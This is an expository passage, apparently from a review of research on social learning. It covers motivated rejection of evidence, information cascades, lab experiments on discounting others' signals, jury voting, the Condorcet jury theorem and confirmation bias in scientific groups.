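If a Bayesian in the queue can learn the truth, motivated people who dislike that truth go on rejecting it. Let a be the probability that a private signal alone leads to the right choice. In the long run, Bayesians choose correctly, and so do motivated people who want the true state. The others are right with probability a. The share of correct choices therefore approaches

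β + ½(1 − β)(1 + a).

With the signals from Cremin's line example, a is 0.75. If nobody is Bayesian, 87.5 per cent of people choose correctly in the long run. The other 12.5 per cent, who want the wrong answer and have a signal that favours it, choose wrongly however much evidence the queue has produced.

So learning in Cremin's sense can occur even when choices are less accurate. The table compares a queue of Bayesians, who all herd together, with queues in which R is low enough to keep every choice informative. Signals are either a or b, and s = 0.

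| Signal accuracy | All Bayesian | All motivated | Half Bayesian, half motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 69.2% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| 0.8 | 94.1% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.9 | 98.8% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

Rejection helps most when signals are weak, because a Bayesian herd then rests on poor evidence. When signals are 90 per cent accurate, the herd is rarely wrong, and the people who refuse to join it make more mistakes than they prevent. With 70 per cent accurate signals, everybody in a Bayesian herd is right 84.5 per cent of the time and everybody is wrong otherwise, whereas in the motivated queue 85 per cent of people are right every time. A public health authority that needs nearly everyone to choose correctly might prefer the Bayesian queue, and one that fears a unanimous mistake would prefer the motivated queue.

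### When people agree and when they split along party lines

Consensus requires evidence that satisfies everybody. For someone who wants B to choose A despite a b signal, the odds on A implied by earlier choices must exceed

[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 + s)/(1 − s)],

where p is the accuracy of the signals. The first factor offsets her signal and the second offsets her tilted prior. The social belief must also be no higher than R, or she will reject it. At s = 0.2, she needs a social belief above 0.69 if signals are 60 per cent accurate, above 0.86 if they are 80 per cent accurate and above 0.93 if they are 90 per cent accurate. If R is 0.9, the last of these is impossible. Any evidence strong enough to outweigh her signal is also strong enough to make her reject it.

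Better information can break a consensus because people with strong signals give them up only for strong evidence from others, which those who dislike its conclusion won't accept. People with weak signals will give them up for modest evidence, which nobody finds threatening enough to reject. Cremin proves that consensus is impossible in every network when signals are nonstationary. Otherwise, consensus is possible but depends on the network, and the social belief has to land between the two limits instead of jumping over them.

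A stronger tilt can instead produce what Cremin calls tribalism, in which all motivated people choose the answer they want regardless of their signals. Suppose signals are 60 per cent accurate, s = 0.5, R = 0.75 and half of the people are Bayesian. Someone who wants A starts by giving it a probability of 0.75, and a b signal isn't strong enough to change her choice. So motivated people choose their own side from the beginning, and only Bayesians' choices convey information. Once A leads by three, the social belief is about 0.65 and the Bayesians start to copy the majority, while everyone who wants B still chooses B. From then on, A gets 75 per cent of the choices and B gets 25 per cent, and the Bayesians are on the right side only 65 per cent of the time.

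Better signals also end this pattern. If they are 80 per cent accurate and nothing else changes, a b signal persuades people who want A, as long as the social belief is still near one half. Choices stay informative at every social belief, and in the long run 95 per cent of people choose correctly, so disagreement falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. Whether better information makes a society more divided therefore depends on whether people previously agreed on one answer or were already choosing by party.

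Cremin emphasises the first possibility and offers it as an explanation of why people disagree about facts when information is so easy to get. A gradual improvement in information could cause a sudden jump in disagreement when it closes the gap in which consensus was possible. Greater connectedness also increases disagreement. If people see enough others whose sources they can also see, the evidence against an unwelcome answer almost always exceeds R, so nearly everyone who dislikes the truth rejects it. Since restricting information or loosening social ties would be hard to defend, Cremin advises making factual questions less politically charged, which would raise R and lower s.

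The historical part of this explanation is uncertain. Cremin acknowledges that few studies have tracked disagreement about facts over time and that it is hard to be confident it has grown. It is also unclear whether the internet gave people better private signals. It did show them more of what others think, but in a queue where everyone already sees all earlier choices, consensus breaks down only if private signals improve or the motivation gets stronger.

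The size of the disagreement doesn't fit the model very well either. In a survey that Cremin cites, 62 per cent of Trump supporters and 25 per cent of Clinton supporters endorsed the false claim that millions of illegal votes were cast in 2016. In the model's long run, nobody who wants a false claim to be false would endorse it. Those who want it to be true would follow their private signals, and with the signals from the line example, only 25 per cent of them would endorse it.

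A different assumption about what people do after rejecting evidence brings the second figure closer. In *Too Much Information & The Death of Political Consensus* (2023), an earlier draft, Cremin assumed that they fall back on their tilted prior instead of treating the states as equally likely. With s = 0.5, about 56 per cent of the people who want the claim to be true would then endorse it. Cremin still discusses this variant in the 2024 draft, where it makes party-line choices more common. Cremin's December 2025 version of the paper keeps the conclusions about learning and consensus.

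### Is it the rejection that matters?

Other biases allow people to reach a consensus on the truth, but the bias in Cremin's model does not. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, built a general framework for people who misinterpret information in different ways, and applied it to cases including partisan bias, overreaction and naive learning. Some people in the model may also be wrong about how common each bias is. The framework gives a criterion for what people believe in the long run and conditions under which disagreement becomes entrenched.

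According to Cremin, one of Bohren and Hauser's theorems implies that people with unbounded signals who see all earlier choices always reach a correct consensus if their models of the world are close enough to the truth. People in Cremin's model know exactly how everyone else reasons and still fail to agree. The results differ because everyone in Bohren and Hauser's applications eventually gives way to strong evidence. A biased person may need more of it, but additional evidence for A never makes her less likely to choose A. In Cremin's model, additional evidence for A can make a biased person less likely to choose A once the social belief passes R.

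The theorem about sample sizes still holds, and learning and consensus still conflict, if the chance of rejection rises gradually with the strength of the evidence instead of jumping at a cut-off, or if each person has her own R. The theorem also holds if people don't reject the evidence completely but replace every extreme social belief with a more moderate one, so that no amount of evidence from others can make them nearly certain.

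Acharya and colleagues' weighted average would set a similar limit on belief in an unwelcome answer, at 1 − w. A tilted prior sets no such limit, and its effect depends on its size. In a line with the same unbounded signals and no rejection, mistakes still die out at s = 0.2. At s = 0.5, choices remain wrong about 16 per cent of the time, because people can no longer tell whether a predecessor followed the evidence or his wishes.

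Learning would be harder if people also rejected unwelcome private signals. People who reject everything they know choose the answer they want, so others learn nothing about the state from their choices. Cremin finds that the sequence can then reach a point where the probability of each choice is the same whichever state is true, and learning stops even though everyone sees all earlier choices.

The results depend on some people rejecting even the strongest evidence. Kunda's account suggests instead that people dismiss weak arguments against what they want to believe but accept strong ones. Cremin also considers this case, assuming that people who dislike a conclusion reject the evidence for it only when the social belief is at or below R. With R = 0.7, people in the line learn the truth and reach consensus, because the first choice is reliable enough for everyone to accept. With R = 0.9,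 the evidence never becomes strong enough for everyone to accept, and the line stays stuck at 83.6 per cent.

Between these extremes, people may reject evidence less often as it gets stronger, but never stop rejecting it entirely. The theorem about sample sizes still holds in this case, but the lasting disagreement can be tiny. If nobody is Bayesian and 1 per cent of the people who dislike the truth reject overwhelming evidence for it, a full queue with the signals from the line example ends up with one wrong choice in 800 instead of one in eight.

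## What experiments with groups have found

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter knows every private signal and can compare how people treat evidence from others with what a Bayesian would do. Most of these experiments ask people to guess what an urn contains, so nobody has an obvious reason to want one answer. Even so, people favour their own evidence over other people's. Experiments about intelligence and politics show how wanting a particular answer changes the way people treat evidence.

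### Cascades that break and re-form

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) recreated the restaurant queue as a game for six people. Each person privately saw a ball from one of two urns, a signal that was right two thirds of the time. They then guessed in turn which urn it came from, knowing the earlier guesses, and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in most of the sequences where the early guesses justified one. But people whose signal contradicted a cascade broke it more than a quarter of the time, which a Bayesian would not do, compared with about 5 per cent of the time for people whose signal agreed with it.

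*Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) used sequences of 20 and 40 people, mostly students at two Californian universities, because six people are too few to show what happens after a cascade breaks. The figures below come from the 2004 working paper. In theory, nearly every sequence should have had one cascade that started within a few choices and lasted to the end.

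| Signal accuracy | People per sequence | Sequences | Sequences with a single, unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades | Average length in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Breaks were informative, since 84 per cent of the people who broke a cascade had a signal against it. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct in more than 21 per cent of cases, whereas after a correct cascade broke, the next was wrong in less than 6 per cent. Cascades therefore tended to correct themselves, but slowly, because most wrong cascades that broke formed again around the same wrong urn.

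In these sequences, 85 per cent of the people who should have been indifferent followed their own signals. This supports Acharya and colleagues' assumption that indifferent people follow their signals rather than toss a coin.

Mistakes alone could explain some of the broken cascades. Goeree and colleagues fitted a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose the worse option more often when they expect to lose little by it, and assume others do the same. The model fitted much better when it also allowed for people overweighting their own signals. They estimated that people counted their own signal as about two and a half signals. With this included, also allowing for people misjudging how error-prone others were barely improved the fit. This is evidence against one form of condescension, in which people think others choose carelessly, though people might still underrate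 others' signals.

Someone who counts her signal two and a half times holds out against a lead of two but gives in to a lead of three. In the weighted average of Acharya and colleagues, she would give in at the same point with a w of about 0.32 if signals are right two thirds of the time, or about 0.14 if they are right five ninths of the time. These values only restate her behaviour in terms of w. Goeree and colleagues describe the bias as base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what one knew before the latest evidence, and mention overconfidence as another interpretation.

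Among people with misleading signals, accuracy kept rising along the sequence, although the standard theory predicts that it would level off after about six choices. This fits the prediction that people who favour their own signals help those who choose after them. The experiment did not test that prediction directly, because it varied the signals and the length of the sequence but not the bias.

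### How much evidence it takes to follow others

Going against the crowd may be right if the crowd is careless. To allow for this, Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 cascade experiments and estimated from the data how often each choice would have been correct. On average, people contradicted their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas people who judged the evidence correctly would have switched at even odds. When following others was the better choice, most people did not follow them.

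The size of this bias is disputed. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on the original paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that happened to occur. Suppose a signal is right two thirds of the time but, by bad luck, is wrong in most of the cases where people faced a particular history of choices. The estimate then implies that they should have ignored their signal, although they could not have known about the bad luck. In a simulation with nearly rational players, Weizsäcker's method counted only 61 per cent of choices as correct in situations that seemed to call for following others. With the true accuracies, the figure was 88 per cent.

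Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then reanalysed 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, using mostly the same experiments.

| When following others was better | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People followed others | 44% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Chance that one's signal is wrong at which half of people abandon it | 68% | 61% |

The bias remained but was smaller. People who should have followed others earned 87 per cent of what the best choice would have paid, compared with 93 per cent for people who should have followed their own signals. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also say that the bias almost disappeared in their own later experiment, which had almost 20,000 decisions and gave participants much more practice.

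Under the weighted average, a person abandons her signal when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1/(2(1 − w)). Weizsäcker's odds of 2 to 1 imply a w of 0.25, and the corrected figure of 61 per cent implies 0.18. Both are higher than the 0.09 that Thaler's experiment on political news implies, even though nobody had a political or personal stake in the urns. People are presumably less attached to a coloured ball than to their party, so much of the apparent w in these experiments probably comes from something other than motivated reasoning.

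### The same evidence from a partner

In cascade experiments, people see others' choices and have to infer the signals behind them. They might discount those choices because they doubt other people's reasoning. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) removed that reason by giving people the signals directly.

Their first experiment took place in Chennai, India, with 500 adults who had about eight years of schooling on average. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red after seeing two sets of random draws. In one round, a participant made both sets of draws herself. In another, a partner made the second set, and the two could talk before guessing. Both partners received the same payment, based on one randomly chosen guess by either of them, so neither could gain by hiding or ignoring information.

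After the conversation, participants' guesses responded 54 per cent less to their partner's draws than to a second set of their own. Poor communication did not cause this gap, since participants still responded about 87 per cent less when the experimenter told them exactly what their partner had drawn, and 46 per cent less when they could then discuss it. An extra draw raised a participant's expected earnings by 3.31 rupees if it was her own, but by only 0.57 rupees if it was her partner's.

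In one round of a second experiment, with 292 people, participants sat beside their partners and watched them draw the balls. They still gave their partner's draws 41 per cent less weight than their own (p = 0.04), which is hard to explain by distrust. The estimate is imprecise because the pandemic stopped recruitment well short of the planned 800 people.

A third experiment moved the task online, with 4,489 participants in Britain and the United States who clicked a button to draw their own balls. They responded 17 per cent less to their partner's draws than to their own. When the computer drew all the balls and only labelled some as the participant's own, the gap fell to 4 per cent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A more detailed statistical model still showed some underweighting of the partner's draws in this case, but less than when participants clicked.

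Conlon and colleagues think people pay more attention to evidence they have actively produced. Memory seems to explain only part of the difference, since people who remembered both sets of draws perfectly still gave their partner's draws 9 per cent less weight than their own (p = 0.06). Rivalry doesn't explain it, because the gap was no smaller when the partner made no guesses and so could not be beaten.

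If participants responded less to their partner's draws because they wanted their own to be right, higher payments for accuracy should have weakened that wish and shrunk the gap, but the gap did not shrink. Most participants, 77 per cent, said they had treated both sets of draws alike, yet this group responded 15 per cent less to their partner's. This shows that they were unaware of the bias, but it does not rule out motivated reasoning, which Kunda thought people were usually unaware of too.

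Participants' first guesses are more informative. In the first experiment, participants who had seen only their own draws moved their guesses just 0.61 points for every point a Bayesian would have moved. People who wanted their signal to be right should have moved more than a Bayesian, like the juror who believes a 60 per cent signal with probability 0.72. General caution about small samples could have hidden a weak wish of this kind, but the results of these experiments can be explained without one.

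In a queue, how much people discount others matters more than why they do it. The detailed model's estimate of the discount is 31 per cent online and 74 per cent after the conversations in Chennai. If customers gave every signal they inferred from others 31 per cent less weight than their own, a lead of two would still outweigh a contrary signal, and the queue would behave as if everyone were Bayesian. With a discount of 74 per cent, only a lead of four or more would outweigh a contrary signal, and at a signal accuracy of 0.7 the cascade would be correct 96.7 per cent of the time instead of 84.5 per cent. A discount of this kind would also not cause a collapse like the one at w = 0.5.

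The discount also depends on who the other person is. In *Learning in the Household*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2021) found that husbands responded less than half as much to information their wives had discovered as to information they had discovered themselves. Wives treated their husbands' information like their own, although women discounted information from strangers as men did. A habit of paying more attention to one's own information would not explain this difference between husbands and wives.

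### When the evidence is about oneself

If people merely overlook evidence from others, they should overlook good and bad news equally. In *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, Oprea and Yuksel (2022) tested whether this holds for news about people's own intelligence.

In the experiment, 220 students in California took a short IQ test. Most were asked whether they had scored in the top half of their session of 20 people. They reported the probability on a slider, which they could adjust at any time. After 45 seconds, 100 of them saw the slider of a partner from the same half. Both partners had the same true answer, so each one's belief was evidence for the other. Another 60 never saw a partner's belief, and the remaining 60 exchanged beliefs about a group they had been randomly assigned to.

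Students in the bottom half initially put their chance of being in the top half at 59 per cent on average, and exchanging beliefs made them more overconfident. The more pessimistic partner in each pair moved on average 53 per cent of the way towards the more optimistic one. The optimist moved only 9 per cent of the way towards the pessimist, which was not distinguishable from zero. If two partners started at 40 and 80 per cent and moved by these proportions, they would end at about 61 and 76, raising their average from 60 to 69. Among students in the bottom half, the pessimists raised their estimates by 17 points, away from the truth. Estimates did not drift in this way among students who saw no partner or who had random groups.

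A Bayesian might respond unevenly if optimistic partners were better informed. Oprea and Yuksel checked for this by estimating how informative each partner's belief was. On a scale where a Bayesian response is 1, students gave encouraging beliefs a weight of 2.8 and discouraging ones a weight of 0.07. This would be rational only if they thought other students were far more pessimistic than those students actually were.

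The same students accepted bad news from another source. Midway through the task, everyone received a test result indicating which half they were in, which was correct 75 per cent of the time. On the same scale, students who had exchanged beliefs gave good results a weight of 1.3 and bad ones 1.25, and neither differed clearly from 1. Oprea and Yuksel suggest that the partner's belief was open to interpretation because nobody knew how well the partner could judge their own score. Students could therefore treat encouraging partners as better judges than discouraging ones.

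This supports Cremin's assumption that people treat some evidence correctly while resisting unwelcome evidence from others, but it does not support the particular rule in Cremin's model. Under that rule, people accept weak evidence against what they want to believe, reject strong evidence against it, and do not exaggerate welcome evidence. These students instead largely ignored discouraging partners and overreacted to encouraging ones. Their response to the test result also suggests that people accept clear evidence, as Kunda would expect, although a result that is right three times in four is far from overwhelming.

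The test result also limits how large w could have been. If a student's evidence gives her a 60 per cent chance of being in the top half, and she wants to be there with w = 0.3, the weighted average implies that she would respond to a good result with a weight of about 0.9 and to a bad one with about 0.7. The estimate for bad results was 1.25, with a standard error of 0.23, so a w of 0.3 looks too high here. A w of 0.1 would be hard to rule out with so few students.

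The two lines of research fit together if people have a general tendency to discount others' evidence, and what they want to believe determines whose evidence they discount. Bolte and Fan (2022) found a similar combination in another IQ experiment. People generally underestimated how likely two identical signals were to come from the same source, and did so more when the signals were flattering. The general tendency is enough to produce the results about queues in which people favour their own signals, but Cremin's conflict between learning and consensus requires selective discounting.

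### Political groups with and without party labels

In political experiments, larger groups have exchanged estimates. For *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* (2018), Guilbeault, Becker and Centola recruited 2,400 American liberals and conservatives online, showed them a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and asked them to forecast its future extent. The ice had been shrinking for decades, but an upturn at the end of the graph could mislead participants. At first, about 40 per cent of conservatives and 26 per cent of liberals got the direction of the trend wrong.

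Some participants then saw the average forecast of several peers in a network containing both liberals and conservatives, and could revise their own. When the screen showed no political information, 88 per cent of conservatives and 86 per cent of liberals ended up forecasting the right direction, and the gap between them disappeared. People who had the same time to reflect but saw no peer forecasts improved much less. Showing the peers' political identities, or even just the logos of the two main parties, reduced the learning and preserved the disagreement.

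The effect of the logos is difficult to explain by distrust of particular people, because the logos did not reveal who had made which forecast and the networks were mixed with or without them. The logos may have led people to assume that their peers were partisan, but it seems at least as likely that they strengthened people's wish to side with their own party. If so, w is not a fixed trait of a person, and changing how a question is presented can raise it. Cremin's advice to make factual questions less politically charged would then work even if nobody's politics changed.

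*The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) reports two online experiments with single-party groups, whose members all want the same answer. The questions were factual ones that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. Participants gave estimates before and after seeing those of peers from their own party. The estimates still became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together, although neither party saw the other's.

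Partisan feeling blocked learning in some mixed groups but not in like-minded ones. Party labels reminded people in the mixed groups of the opposing side, and some of the evidence came from that side. Nobody in the like-minded groups had to accept a correction from an opponent, so members who were badly wrong could move towards more moderate members of their own party without being disloyal to it.

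Agreement among like-minded people does not alone explain the improvement, because Oprea and Yuksel's pairs were also like-minded and became less accurate. The effect depends on who revises their estimates most. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the group average, the average does not change. It improves if the people whose errors pull it away from the truth move further than the others. In the IQ experiment, among students in the bottom half, the pessimists moved most, and they had been closest to the truth.

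The kind of question may explain the difference. A political estimate can be far off, and people who have no idea of the answer have reason to follow others. Beliefs about their own intelligence matter more to them personally, and they can easily dismiss their peers as poor judges of themselves. No experiment described here separates these explanations, and the political groups neither voted nor chose in sequence. Everyone in them could revise their answers after seeing the others', which gives more chances to correct errors than a single irrevocable choice does.

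### Do voters think about being pivotal?

The results on motivated voters depend heavily on whether people reason as if their vote decided the outcome. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this with groups of three and six. Two jars stood for guilt and innocence, and each person's private signal was right 70 per cent of the time. Some groups decided by majority, and others needed a unanimous vote to convict.

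When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict, and their votes are evidence of guilt. She should therefore sometimes vote to convict even if her own signal points to innocence. Equilibrium theory predicts that a juror with such a signal votes to convict 31 per cent of the time in a group of three and 65 per cent in a group of six. Participants who could not discuss the case did so about 36 per cent of the time in groups of three and 48 per cent in groups of six, and less often under majority rule. The voting rule therefore affected their votes as the theory predicts, but group size had a smaller effect than predicted.

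This shortfall made wrongful convictions less likely. If all jurors with a signal of guilt vote to convict, six jurors in equilibrium would convict an innocent defendant 19 per cent of the time. At the observed rate of 48 per cent, they would do so about 7 per cent of the time. In the experiment, unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, although the theory had predicted more. Group decisions can therefore differ considerably from the equilibrium prediction even when each voter's behaviour is fairly close to it.

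People who vote strategically may have learned to do so by trial and error, without working out what a decisive vote would imply. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, made this reasoning as simple as possible. A participant voted on whether a ball was red or blue, together with two computers that knew its colour. If the ball was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue only some of the time. The participant's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so she should have voted blue whatever her own information.

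Between 50 and 80 per cent of participants did not vote this way, depending on how much feedback they had. More experience and hints did not remove the mistake. People did much better when they saw the computers' votes before casting their own. They could learn from a disagreement they observed, but struggled to imagine one and work out what it would mean.

This matters more for voting than for sequential choice. A customer in a queue sees the crowd, so her task resembles the easier version of the experiment. Acharya and colleagues' motivated voter must imagine a tie and apply Bayes' rule to it exactly, even though she is biased about her own signal. Most people seem unable to do this even without a bias.

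This failure does little harm where sincere voting already makes large juries reliable, but it does more where one motivated camp is much larger than the other, because the result then depends on voters who correct for the imbalance. In the earlier experiment on the swing voter's curse, people partly did so, perhaps because, unlike voters in a real election, they knew how many partisan votes there were and could practise.

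### The missing comparison

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published up to late 2026, varies what people want to be true and then measures the group's accuracy both when it votes and when its members choose in sequence. The cascade and jury experiments measure group decisions but don't give people a stake in which answer is true. Oprea and Yuksel vary what people want to be true, but their pairs never make a joint decision.

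Such an experiment looks feasible for sequences. In Acharya and colleagues' model, with a signal accuracy of 0.7, raising w from 0 to 0.3 increases the share of correct cascades from 84.5 to 92.7 per cent. An experimenter would need about 230 sequences of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and Goeree and colleagues ran 322 in total. Creating a wish of known strength would be harder. Having people draw their own signals instead of being given them would make them more attached to those signals, but through attention if Conlon and colleagues are right. Paying everyone a bonus if the state turns out to be A, whatever they choose, would come closer to creating a wish for a particular answer.

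For voting, the same model predicts that motivation changes average accuracy in the earlier jury of five by only about 0.04 percentage points, a difference that would take millions of juries to detect. A better voting experiment would make most voters want the same answer, because the theory predicts that majorities fail in that case.

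## Arguments about the reliability of juries, electorates and open inquiry

Defenders of juries, elections and free debate have no experiment of that kind to cite, so they rely on more general arguments. Some claim that individual errors cancel out in a crowd, and others that individual bias makes groups better informed. Some also hope that a sound procedure can settle disputes.

### Do individual errors cancel out?

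The "miracle of aggregation" is the argument that an electorate can choose well even if most voters know almost nothing. It assumes that a few voters know the right answer and that the others guess, so the guessers' votes split about evenly. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, treats this as a result related to Condorcet's theorem, in which a fixed share of voters is always right and everyone else is right half the time.

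Suppose that 1 per cent of a million voters are informed and give the right side a lead of 10,000 votes. If the other 990,000 vote at random, the standard deviation of their lead is only about 1,000 votes, so the informed minority almost certainly decides the result.

A small shared error reverses this. If the uninformed voters choose correctly 49 per cent of the time instead of 50, they give the wrong side an expected lead of 19,800 votes, almost twice as many as the informed voters can offset.

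The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters share errors. Caplan compared how economists and the American public answered a 1996 survey about the economy. The public was more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, and more pessimistic in general. Most of the gap remained after adjusting for differences such as income and ideology. Caplan's explanation is that a false belief about policy does almost no harm to the voter who holds it. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a similar case in *Against Democracy* (2016), and argues that systems which give better-informed citizens more political power deserve serious consideration.

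Caplan's comparison reveals errors only if the economists are right where they differ from the public. A shared error also need not make the majority wrong. If a bias lowers voters' accuracy from 70 to 55 per cent, a large electorate still almost certainly chooses correctly. The majority errs when the bias puts more than half of the votes on the wrong side, for example when one motivated camp is too large for the sincere voters to offset. Nothing guarantees that errors cancel, as Caplan and Brennan argue, but they would still have to show for each question that the bias is large enough to mislead the majority.

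Romaniega Sancho offers a more general objection. Suppose that each voter's chance of being right is drawn independently from a distribution with a mean of one half. Then, with probability 1, the electorate does not become reliable as it grows. This is a strong assumption for someone who knows nothing about voters, because independent draws make the average accuracy of a large electorate almost exactly one half. If all voters instead had the same unknown accuracy, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a large electorate would be reliable with probability one half.

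Giving competent voters more weight can make a group's decisions more accurate. In one of Romaniega Sancho's examples, two experts are each right 90 per cent of the time and three other voters are each right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one expert. If each expert's vote counts three times as much as an ordinary vote, the group is right 92.7 per cent of the time, because the other voters matter only when the experts disagree. But someone has to measure competence, and people who want a particular answer have a reason to dispute the measurement.

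### Independence and competence

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argue that two conditions of Condorcet's theorem, independence and competence, are hard to justify together. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so if one juror wrongly thinks an innocent defendant guilty, the evidence was probably misleading and the other jurors are more likely to be wrong too. Independence becomes plausible only if one holds fixed every influence the jurors share, including the evidence. But then competence becomes implausible, because some evidence misleads most people who see it.

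In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore let voters' accuracy vary from problem to problem and assume only that it tends to exceed one half. For example, an accuracy of 0.7 must be more likely than one of 0.3. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption, but they do not become infallible. Their reliability approaches the share of problems on which a voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which the chances are even.

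Suppose that the evidence is good in 80 per cent of trials and misleading in the rest. Each juror is right 70 per cent of the time when the evidence is good and 30 per cent of the time when it is misleading. A single juror is then right in 62 per cent of trials, and a majority vote of 11 jurors is right in 75 per cent. No jury, however large, is right in more than 80 per cent. Someone who knew only that a single juror is right 62 per cent of the time, and assumed that jurors' votes were independent, would expect a majority vote of 101 jurors to be right 99 per cent of the time.

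A shared wish can make majority voting as unreliable as misleading evidence can. If most voters want A to be true strongly enough to ignore their signals, they will usually be wrong when B is true.

Robert Goodin and Spiekermann still defend epistemic democracy, the view that democracy is valuable partly because it tends to reach correct decisions. In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), they compare the electorate with an ideal judge who makes the best possible use of the available evidence. Misleading evidence would lead that judge astray too, so it is not an objection to voting in particular. They also argue that an electorate can remain reliable even when many voters defer to opinion leaders. If voters took their opinions from 51 independent newspapers with equal readerships, each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 93 per cent of the time, however many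 voters there were.

This is a good answer to the problem of shared evidence, but it does not address shared motivation. An ideal judge would not let her dislike of a conclusion make her misread good evidence for it. The defence therefore works only if most voters respond correctly to whatever good evidence they have, which Caplan denies.

People who know Condorcet's theorem may also stop voting independently. List and Pettit (2003), in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, imagine a group whose members truthfully reveal their private judgements before they vote. If seven of eleven think the defendant guilty, the other four should reason that the majority is more likely to be right and change their minds. The vote is then unanimous but no more reliable than the original majority of seven, and an outsider can no longer tell how strong the evidence was from the size of the majority. The greater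 danger is that people leave judging to others, since each gains little from forming her own opinion. Someone who wants her own signal to be right would neither defer to the majority nor leave judging to others, so in this respect her bias protects the independence that the theorem needs.

### Does individual bias serve the group?

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber make a broader case for bias in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They argue that people look mainly for arguments that support their own view, but judge other people's arguments more carefully than their own. If the members of a group disagree but want the right answer, each can make the best case for one side and leave its weaknesses for the others to find. The bias that looks like a defect in someone reasoning alone then lets the group divide the work efficiently.

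Groups sometimes reason much better than their members. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9 per cent of students working alone solved a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, compared with 75 per cent of small groups. But people can usually recognise the solution to this puzzle once somebody explains it, whereas a jury has no comparable way to check whether a witness lied.

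The claim that people judge opposing arguments fairly is more doubtful in politics. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave people equally strong arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and many moved further towards the side they already favoured. Oprea and Yuksel's students also dismissed partners whose views were discouraging, although they had no arguments to assess. In a group that agrees from the start, nobody has a motive to argue for the other side.

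### Bias when evidence depends on what people try

Bias can also help a group by making its members keep testing options that others have given up. The history of research on stomach ulcers, as usually told, shows how a group can neglect a correct idea when too few members persist with it. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that made the relevant bacterium hard to see. Palmer found no bacteria living in the stomach and convinced most researchers that bacteria could not cause ulcers. Few people pursued the idea until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980, and antibiotics are now a standard treatment.

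In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study this kind of premature agreement. In some circumstances, a scientific community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, though it took longer to reach a correct conclusion. Misleading results then reached fewer people, and somebody was more likely to go on testing the better theory. Such a community needs what Zollman later called "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test each option but eventually ends. Stubborn scientists can also provide it, but if they communicate little as well, the disagreement may never end.

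*Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor 2026) adds confirmation bias to a model of this type. The model uses a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. The arms could represent two medical treatments, A and B. A works 49.9 per cent of the time and B works 50 per cent. Each simulated group has 3 to 11 members. They start with random beliefs, as if each had seen a few earlier trials, and then repeat the following steps.

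1. Each member works out the success rate she expects from each treatment. If she has counted α successes and β failures, it is α/(α + β).
2. She tests the treatment with the higher expected rate 1,000 times.
3. She shares the result with everyone.
4. She adds her own result to her counts, and decides separately whether to accept each of the others'.

To make that decision, she calculates λ, the probability that her current beliefs give to exactly the result reported. She accepts the result with probability

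λ^t,

where t is the strength of her confirmation bias. At t = 0 she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the result 56 per cent of the time at t = 0.25 and 17 per cent of the time at t = 0.75.

The two treatments are very similar. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about two million trials of each, so early results often mislead. If everyone comes to prefer A, nobody tests B any more, and the group never corrects its mistake. Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of group size and bias, and found that groups agreed on B more often as t rose from 0 to 0.75. Members who favoured B took longer to give it up, and their test results eventually persuaded the others.

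Bias slowed agreement. Without it, every group agreed within 10,000 rounds, but at t = 0.75 a few per cent had still not agreed after 30,000. The benefit of bias also depends on the problem being hard. When the treatments in Gabriel and O'Connor's model differ by 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.1, nearly every group succeeds without any bias. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) had made a similar point about limiting communication.

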